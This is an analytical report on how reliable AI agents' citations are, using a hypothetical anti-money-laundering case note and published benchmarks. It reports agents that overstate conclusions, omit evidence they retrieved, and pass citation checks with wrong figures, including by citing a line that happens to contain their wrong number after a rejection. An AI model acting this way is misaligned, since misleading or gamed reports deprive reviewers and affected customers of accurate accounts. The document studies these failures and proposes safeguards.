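| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Every GPT-5.4 link in the table worked, but fewer than half of its cited claims passed the fact check. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored lower than their predecessors. The three open models often failed to produce a cited report.

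A claim can fail the fact check even if it is true and its citations are good, because the software judged each sentence against one source at a time. The 97% in Marlow's note would fail against both the wire record and the deposits, even with both correctly cited. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the agent never meant it to cover.

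Long pages may also have caused false failures. The relevance test covered only 5,000 characters of each source. The paper doesn't state whether the fact check had the same limit, but if it did, a fact further down a long page would have counted as missing.

The judge could also err in the agents' favour. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that leading models can mistake a shared topic for support when they check legal citations. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge against a manual review of 50 to 100 verdicts but don't report how often the two agreed.

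The sample may be smaller than it appears. The share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%. These figures are possible with 30 questions per model but not with 130.

### Why accuracy fell as agents searched more

The researchers also varied the maximum number of tool calls, meaning searches and page visits, for two models. The share of claims that passed the fact check fell sharply:

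| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At least 92% of links worked and were relevant at every setting. Onweller and colleagues therefore attribute the errors to information overload, meaning that the agent still finds suitable pages but mixes up their contents. This explanation is plausible and fits Hirsch and colleagues' finding that agents made the fewest errors when they summarised one document at a time.

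But an agent that reads more pages may also write more sentences that combine several sources, and this test fails such sentences even when the citations are right. Individual scores in the table are uncertain too. Claude's three scores at 50 calls match 48, 48 and 30 out of 49 citations. With a sample that small, the true rate behind the 61.2% could be anywhere from about 47% to 74%. GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17% is too large to dismiss as sampling error.

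A bank can act before it has determined the cause. The agent can write each claim right after retrieving the record, or reopen the record before writing, instead of relying on what it read 40 calls earlier.

### Results on newer models

Unsupported citations are an old problem, and the systems described here are all now out of date. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2023 audit of AI search engines in which sources fully supported only about half of the sentences. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes SourceCheckup, a 2025 test of seven models in which the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. By 2025, legal researchers were also asking whether commercial research tools were really "hallucination-free".

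*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations that agents gave when answering unsolved biomedical questions. Only 0.7% didn't lead to a real paper. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that didn't support the claim according to one judge model, and 10.6% according to a second. One agent's claim that a vaccine was about 91% effective was roughly right, but the paper it cited was a study of eye disease.

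*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) looked at conclusions instead of single facts. For each conclusion in a report, one model searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched them for exceptions and contrary evidence. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the conclusion materially overstates the evidence.

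On the largest of four question sets, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more for overstatement, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The share was at least 22% for every system on every set. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, which a bank would notice if it compared citations with its snapshots. Across each system's reports, the number of documents cited was barely correlated with overstatement (0.03), so reading more sources doesn't always lead to more overstatement.

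These percentages aren't comparable with those from the fact checks, because they cover only conclusions, where overstatement is most likely. In a case note, the conclusion is F, the judgment that determines whether the bank files a report.

### Tests on a closed set of documents

An agent investigating Marlow works mostly with the bank's own records, so tests with a fixed set of documents are a better guide than tests on the web. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines. Every model received the same sections and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim. Code checked the quotations, and a judge model decided whether they fully supported the claims. The judge model agreed closely with two human annotators.

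| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Claims with full support in the quotation or elsewhere in the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |

In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy. The quotation it cited supported the aspirin and the dose but not the 12 weeks. For nearly half of this model's claims, the missing evidence was in text it had received but not quoted. Its sentences were longer than GPT-5.4's, but it scored lower even on sentences of similar length.

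The remaining 15% of its claims had more serious problems. Of 658 claims, 13 had no genuine quotation, 54 overstated the strength of a recommendation, the group it applied to, or a cause, and 31 (about 5%) contained details the judge couldn't find in any section the model had received. A reviewer relying on the quotations would question 63% of the claims to find that 15%. Requiring quotations to support every point of a sentence improved the results for most models, and a bank could add the same instruction at no cost.

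*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) measured the errors that survive a citation check. Ten small open models answered 1,000 questions about company filings. Each model saw three pages per question and had to return a number, its scale, the page and a quotation containing the number. Code rejected an answer if the quotation wasn't on the cited page or didn't contain the number.

Depending on the model and settings, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 were wrong but passed every check. In the basic setup, 57% of these errors were in the unit or scale, and 30% came from the wrong period or column of the right line. For example, a model asked about a nine-month change in Bank of America's derivatives quoted the correct line but chose the wrong figure from the four it contains.

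The checks caught at most about 54% of the wrong figures from one model, Microsoft's Phi-4. They rejected 177 of its answers and passed at least 151 wrong figures, so the catch rate is no higher than that even if all 177 rejected answers were wrong. Phi-4 dates from 2024, and a stronger model would make fewer errors, but it could still pick the wrong number from a genuine quotation that contains several.

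Sending rejected answers back to the model, as the triage system does, raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points. But it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the check, and significantly increased that number for four models. A model can satisfy the check by citing a line that contains its wrong number. When code rejects a citation in a case note, the bank should therefore keep the first version and show the reviewer what changed. For four of the five models that could reason at length before answering, doing so significantly reduced the number of wrong answers that passed.

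Which check exposes an error also depends on the agent that made it. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) examined false claims in memos by four agents. Comparing the memos with a store of official figures exposed 75% of Codex's false claims, but only 34% to 38% of those by Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. Searching the source text exposed most of the rest for these three. Similarly, code that compares amounts with the ledger could miss a false statement about what Marlow told the bank.

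### Which results apply to a case file

Every test that measured both found more citations that existed than citations that supported their claims:

| Test | Documents | Citation exists | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres and colleagues, best version | Synthetic alerts | 98% | 88% |
| Onweller and colleagues, closed models | Open web | 94–100% | 39–77% |
| Jeong | Biomedical papers | 99% | 84% |
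| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Four guidelines | 98% | 37% |

The last column mixes different definitions of support, so readers can't use the table to rank the systems. It does show that the gap remains even when systems work from a closed set of documents.

Broken and invented links matter much less in a case file, where code can catch them. But wherever the documents come from, an agent can have the right record and still quote too little, read the wrong column or overstate a conclusion. A bank should expect these errors, but it can't assume the published rates apply. A transaction row contains far less text than a web page, which makes a wrong detail easier to spot. Ledgers also contain many nearly identical rows, which makes it harder to tell which row a claim refers to. *Beyond fabrication* describes this as the hard part with experiment logs, where one value can appear in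 many entries.

These tests provide the least evidence about the errors that could do Marlow the most harm. None of them gave an agent records about two people with the same name, and none counted how often a report left out a document that would have changed its conclusion.

| Error | On the open web | In a closed set of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 3–13% of links (Rao and colleagues); 0.7% of citations didn't resolve (Jeong) | 2% of cited identifiers (Torres and colleagues) |
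| Unsupported claim | 23–61% of cited claims failed the fact check, for closed models (Onweller and colleagues) | 12% of sentences (Torres and colleagues); incomplete or missing quotations for 24% of GPT-5.4's claims and 63% of Claude Opus 5's (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Wrong number | No separate figure | Numerical error rate of 0.03 (Torres and colleagues); 1.6–16.7% of answers were wrong but passed every check (Nandula) |
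| Wrong entity | 1.5% of false positives in company searches (KYBench) | On questions about groups of investment firms, about 91% of numbers matched the source but fewer than half described the right thing (*NumTrace*) |
| Missing evidence | At least 22% of conclusions overstated what the cited documents showed (Singha Roy and colleagues); omitted documents not counted | Models failed to answer "not found" for 0–22% of questions whose answer was absent (Nandula); omitted records not counted |

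## What a fully cited note can still get wrong

Suppose Marlow's note has passed every check so far. Statement D is gone, the total in B excludes the reversed deposit, and each of the 12 remaining claims cites a record that supports it. The note could still mislead the person who decides whether to file:

| Error | Variant of the Marlow case | Why the citations look right |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted evidence | The customer file contains a contract in which Marlow agrees to buy fabric from Orient Weave for $128,000 | The wire record is genuine, and the note never mentions a contract |
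| Narrow search | The agent read only March's transactions, but Marlow deposits this much cash several times a year, after trade fairs | All 14 deposits are genuine |
| False source | David Chen is a nominee manager, who lends his name while somebody else runs the company | The registry does list Chen |
| Outdated source | The customer file dates from 2021, and Marlow has since opened two shops that take cash | The file does describe an importer |
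| Conclusion that doesn't follow | The note concludes that Marlow launders money for somebody else | The deposits and the wire both happened |

### Evidence the agent saw and left out

The contract provides an ordinary explanation for the wire but not for the cash. Omitting the contract undermines F3, the judgment that the wire doesn't fit the business, even though every factual sentence remains true.

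Agents sometimes leave out evidence they have already retrieved. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tested agents that investigate network intrusions and write cited reports. When the agents had fewer logs to search, their reports no longer cited enough evidence for some of the attackers' actions. In 27.3% of these cases, the agents' queries had still returned all the evidence needed. The figure was 55.6% in a variant that changed how the logs were retained.

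In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent trace illicit funds in 24 real cryptocurrency cases. The agent started from a few known transfers, searched a public ledger and submitted the transfers it considered relevant. In one case, its queries returned all 189 relevant transfers, but it submitted six transfers, of which only one was relevant. The agent had been given that one at the start.

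Fu and colleagues also compared four models on their largest case, the Bybit theft. On average, at least 87% of the transfers each model submitted were relevant. But GPT-6 Astra submitted 52% of the relevant transfers it had seen, while the three GPT-5.6 models submitted less than 5%. A reviewer who checked only what the models submitted would have missed this difference.

Some omissions are sensible. In another case, the agent saw 193 relevant transfers but left them out, and 192 of them had a value of zero. Fu and colleagues suggest recording such decisions so that a reviewer can tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight.

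Torres and colleagues partly address this problem in alert triage by requiring a field for contradicting and missing evidence. The field takes little effort to add, but an agent can fill it with trivia, and an agent that didn't see why the contract mattered won't list the contract there either.

A separate agent can look for contrary evidence instead, like the "skeptic" that Singha Roy and colleagues used to test conclusions. In one example, a paper reported that people preferred a new image model to an older one, but the new model scored lower on another test in the paper's table. The skeptic reads every document once per claim, so 12 claims and 40 records would take 480 readings. Checking only the two judgments, F2 and F3, would take 80. For a case note, the skeptic should read the whole file, because the contract isn't among the cited records.

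A bank that plants omissions in its test notes can make them harder to spot by including a statement of uncertainty. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) gives an example in which an agent's main findings are deleted from its working notes but a remark about what remains uncertain is kept, so the passage still sounds careful. Staff could remove the contract from a test copy of Marlow's note, write "the bank has not established the purpose of the wire", and see whether a reviewer looks for the contract.

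### Searches that stop too early

A field for contradicting evidence doesn't help if the agent never retrieved that evidence. This was the main problem in the three largest cases that Fu and colleagues tested:

| Case | Relevant transfers | Transfers submitted | Submitted transfers that were relevant | Relevant transfers submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlusToken | 48,074 | 903 | 100.0% | 1.9% |
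| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94.2% | 1.0% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 1,800 | 85.2% | 0.4% |

Every transfer in the PlusToken answer was relevant, but the answer left out 98% of the network. The agent was limited to 50 rounds of queries, so a complete answer was unrealistic for a case this large. It did much better on smaller cases, and across all 24 cases its queries returned an average of 85% of the relevant transfers. Most bank alerts are closer in size to the smaller cases, but an alert on a large company with thousands of counterparties may not be.

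A search checklist can prevent the more predictable gaps. For cash alerts, it might require a year of transactions from every account, records of past contact with the customer, and a search on each major recipient. A year of transactions would show that Marlow's deposits in March were normal for the company.

Planning a search also seems to help. In the adverse-media test by Ahn and colleagues, telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan its investigation around hypotheses raised its F1 from 77.9% to 87.7%. But small changes in the request's wording moved the score by as much as 10 points, so the gain may be partly due to wording. A bank should therefore test the exact wording of its checklist.

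The agent should also list what it did not search. Fu and colleagues recommend recording unexplored branches and unfinished queries. Marlow's note could state that the agent did not examine transactions before 3 March or the ownership of Orient Weave. A reviewer could then decide whether these gaps matter.

Longer searches take more time and produce more material to read. A checklist also covers only what its author thought of, and no search of the bank's own systems will find Marlow's account at another bank.

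### Registries that publish false information

A citation lets the reader trust the source instead of the agent, but it doesn't show that what the source says is true. A false statement can be more convincing when the note cites an official source for it.

False entries can be common in a company registry. According to *Then and now* (2025), Britain's Companies House queried and removed false or misleading information affecting 100,400 companies in the year to March 2025. That is roughly 2% of the about 5.5 million companies on the register, and it includes only the false entries that somebody found. In an investigation of cloned restaurant companies, Companies House removed 965 companies and 2,895 fraudulent appointments.

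Companies House has required new directors and controlling owners to verify their identities since 18 November 2025, and it gave existing ones up to a year to do so. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) states that the registry had issued 3.81 million verification codes by the end of March and expected to verify 6 to 7 million people by November. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* reports that the registry sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November and May, and that 183,000 controlling shareholders were in default. The registry was still chasing unverified people in August, according to ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* (2026).

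Even complete verification wouldn't expose a nominee, because it can show that David Chen is who he says he is but not that he runs the company. The Companies House report lists front directors and complicit service providers among the common forms of abuse. Service providers as a group had verified 783,000 people by March.

Marlow's entry is in Florida, so these figures don't show how reliable it is. But a nominee could pass the same kind of identity check anywhere.

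Careful wording limits this kind of error. "The registry lists David Chen as manager" is true even if Chen is a nominee. The error appears when a summary shortens this to "Chen runs Marlow". That claim needs other evidence, such as who signs for the account and who gives instructions to the branch.

### What a second source adds

A second source helps only if its information has a different origin. A commercial database that copies the state registry will always match it. In the test by Ahn and colleagues, a human analyst screening the media company Ozy Media listed three news articles under an extra risk category, but at least two only repeated news of a conviction already listed under fraud.

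Requiring a second source can also suppress true findings. When Ahn and colleagues required an agent to corroborate each finding before reporting it, its F1 rose by only 1.3 percentage points, and it became more likely to omit genuine findings in rare categories such as money laundering. A case note should therefore keep a claim that rests on one source and label it as such.

Later events can make an accurate source misleading. Ozy Media's chief executive received a 116-month sentence for fraud, but a presidential commutation removed the penalties in March 2025. A note that cited only the sentencing would accurately describe a punishment that no longer applied. The conviction would still matter to a bank, but the note's reader should know about both the sentence and the commutation.

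For Marlow, the note should show the date of the customer file beside F1. If the file is five years old, someone should look for newer evidence, such as card payments from the shops. The bank can also ask Marlow about its business, but it must not reveal that it has filed or is preparing a SAR.

### Forged documents in the customer file

The contract that explains the wire could be a forgery. Marlow supplied it, and a customer who is laundering money has a strong reason to invent a purchase. A matching hash can't show whether Marlow made up the contract the day before the bank saved it, and an automatic support check will confirm that the contract names Orient Weave and $128,000 even if it is forged.

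The note should therefore say that Marlow supplied a contract for $128,000 of fabric, not that the wire paid for fabric. To confirm the purchase, the bank needs evidence that Marlow doesn't control, such as the shipping company's own record of the delivery. Getting it could take days or weeks, and the bank may have only 30 days to file.

Independent records can confirm a shipment without revealing that the price is false. Suppose Orient Weave ships fabric worth $40,000 and invoices Marlow for $128,000. The contract, invoice and customs declaration can all show the inflated price, so only someone who knows what the fabric is worth would notice the extra $88,000.

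### Conclusions that do not follow

The deposits and the wire could mean that Marlow launders money for somebody else, hides its own sales from the tax authorities, or simply spends its shops' takings on stock. The evidence favours laundering only to the extent that the pattern is more common among launderers than among innocent businesses.

Suppose that 1 in 50 businesses like Marlow launders money, and that the pattern is ten times as common among those that do. Seeing the pattern raises the chance of laundering to 17%. If a genuine contract means the pattern is only twice as common among launderers, the chance falls to 4%. These numbers are invented, but they show how an omitted document can undermine a conclusion even when every cited fact is true.

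Agents often get this step wrong. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports the results of L1 AML Bench, which tested 14 models on 79 money-laundering alert investigations. A model passed only if it made the right escalation decision and wrote an accurate, defensible record.

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Best pass rate (Gemini 4 Argon) | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% |
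| Decisions that matched human analysts' | 65% |
| Attempts that also met the standard for reasoning and documentation | 28% |
| Average pass rate with ten or more counterparties | 13% |
| Cases that every model failed | 24 of 79 |

Choosing at random between escalating and closing a case would match the analysts' decision half the time. The record was inadequate for 57% of the agent's decisions that did match, so a bank that checked only the decisions would overrate its agent.

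For 11 of the 14 models, errors of judgment rather than data caused at least 70% of the wrong decisions. If such a model had the average match rate of 65%, correcting all its data errors would raise that rate to about 76% at most. Eight models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged harmless activity.

Bretton AI, which makes the scorecard software described earlier, built the benchmark. Y Combinator's company profile, *Bretton AI*, advertises the company's output as "traced, cited, and audit-ready". Poor results for general-purpose models help to sell specialised ones. The sample is also small. With 79 cases, a pass rate of 43% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the top models is uncertain. Randall doesn't separate poor citations from poor reasoning in the records that failed.

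O'Donoghue (2026) reports a similar result in *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*. The evaluation company Cove Labs gave models from four leading providers 110 expert-written fraud scenarios, and even the best model got about a third of the risk ratings wrong.

The same model can also reach different conclusions from the same facts. Ahn and colleagues ran three agents three times on each business, and the agents' verdicts were consistent in 71% to 83% of cases. In one case, all three runs found a discrimination lawsuit against an oilfield company that had ended in a settlement and dismissal. One run flagged the lawsuit as a risk, and the other two cleared the company.

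A narrower conclusion is often enough, because the filing rule requires a reason for suspicion, not proof of laundering. The note can say that the bank has found no lawful explanation for the cash. But if the agent overlooked the trade fairs, even that statement could lead to an unnecessary report.

### A second investigator with the raw file

The most thorough remedy is to have a second person investigate the alert without seeing the agent's note. They work from the original records, choose their own searches and write a conclusion before comparing it with the agent's. They might find the contract, look at earlier months or question what the wire proves.

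Reinvestigating a case by hand costs about as much as the first investigation would have cost without an agent. Ahn and colleagues estimate that just searching for bad news about one business takes a person about 30 minutes and costs about $30. In *AI-native managed services for AML*, Bretton says that outsourcing firms typically check only 5% to 15% of cases. Bretton competes with those firms and may understate the figure, but a low rate is plausible because few banks could afford to investigate every alert twice. If a bank rechecked a random 10% of cases, it would leave about nine in ten wrong notes unchecked. It should therefore favour cases with many counterparties, judgments that depend on one source, and alerts that the agent recommends closing.

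A second AI agent would be cheaper, but it may fail on the same cases. With an average pass rate of 28%, if the 14 models in L1 AML Bench had failed independently on equally hard cases, all of them would have failed about one case in 79:

79 × 0.72¹⁴ ≈ 0.8

In fact, they all failed 24 cases. Some cases were clearly harder than others, and the analysts' reference answers may be wrong in a few. Either way, agreement between two models is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigators.

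People can also make the same mistake. Two investigators who read the same forged contract may both believe it. When two investigators disagree, neither is necessarily wrong, since Ahn and colleagues note that senior analysts differ on about one case in six. The bank then has to pay a third person to decide.

### Do dense citations make weak conclusions look sound?

A note with many citations looks thorough, and the experiments on readers' trust suggest that people trust it more for this reason, even when they don't open the sources. Marlow's note cites 19 records: 14 deposits, the wire, the registry entry, the registry's dated filings, the search log and the customer file. But only the customer file records what business Marlow told the bank to expect. If that file is out of date, the other 18 records can't show that the cash is unusual for Marlow.

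The opposing argument is that citations make a weak conclusion easier to challenge. If F2 lists its premises, a reviewer can see that it depends on a file from 2021. In an uncited note, the reviewer would have to find the file first. The oilfield company's case supports this, because anyone who knew that the lawsuit had ended in a settlement and dismissal could quickly question the run that flagged it.

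Citations help in this way only if somebody uses them to challenge the note. Marlow can't, because the bank isn't allowed to tell it about a SAR. Law enforcement receives the narrative but has to request the supporting documents. So challenging the note falls mainly to the bank's reviewer, who should write down the best innocent explanation and cite the evidence against it. For Marlow, the explanation would be that the cash came from its shops and trade fairs and paid for fabric. If the reviewer can't cite anything against that, the note isn't ready for a decision, even if every claim has a source.
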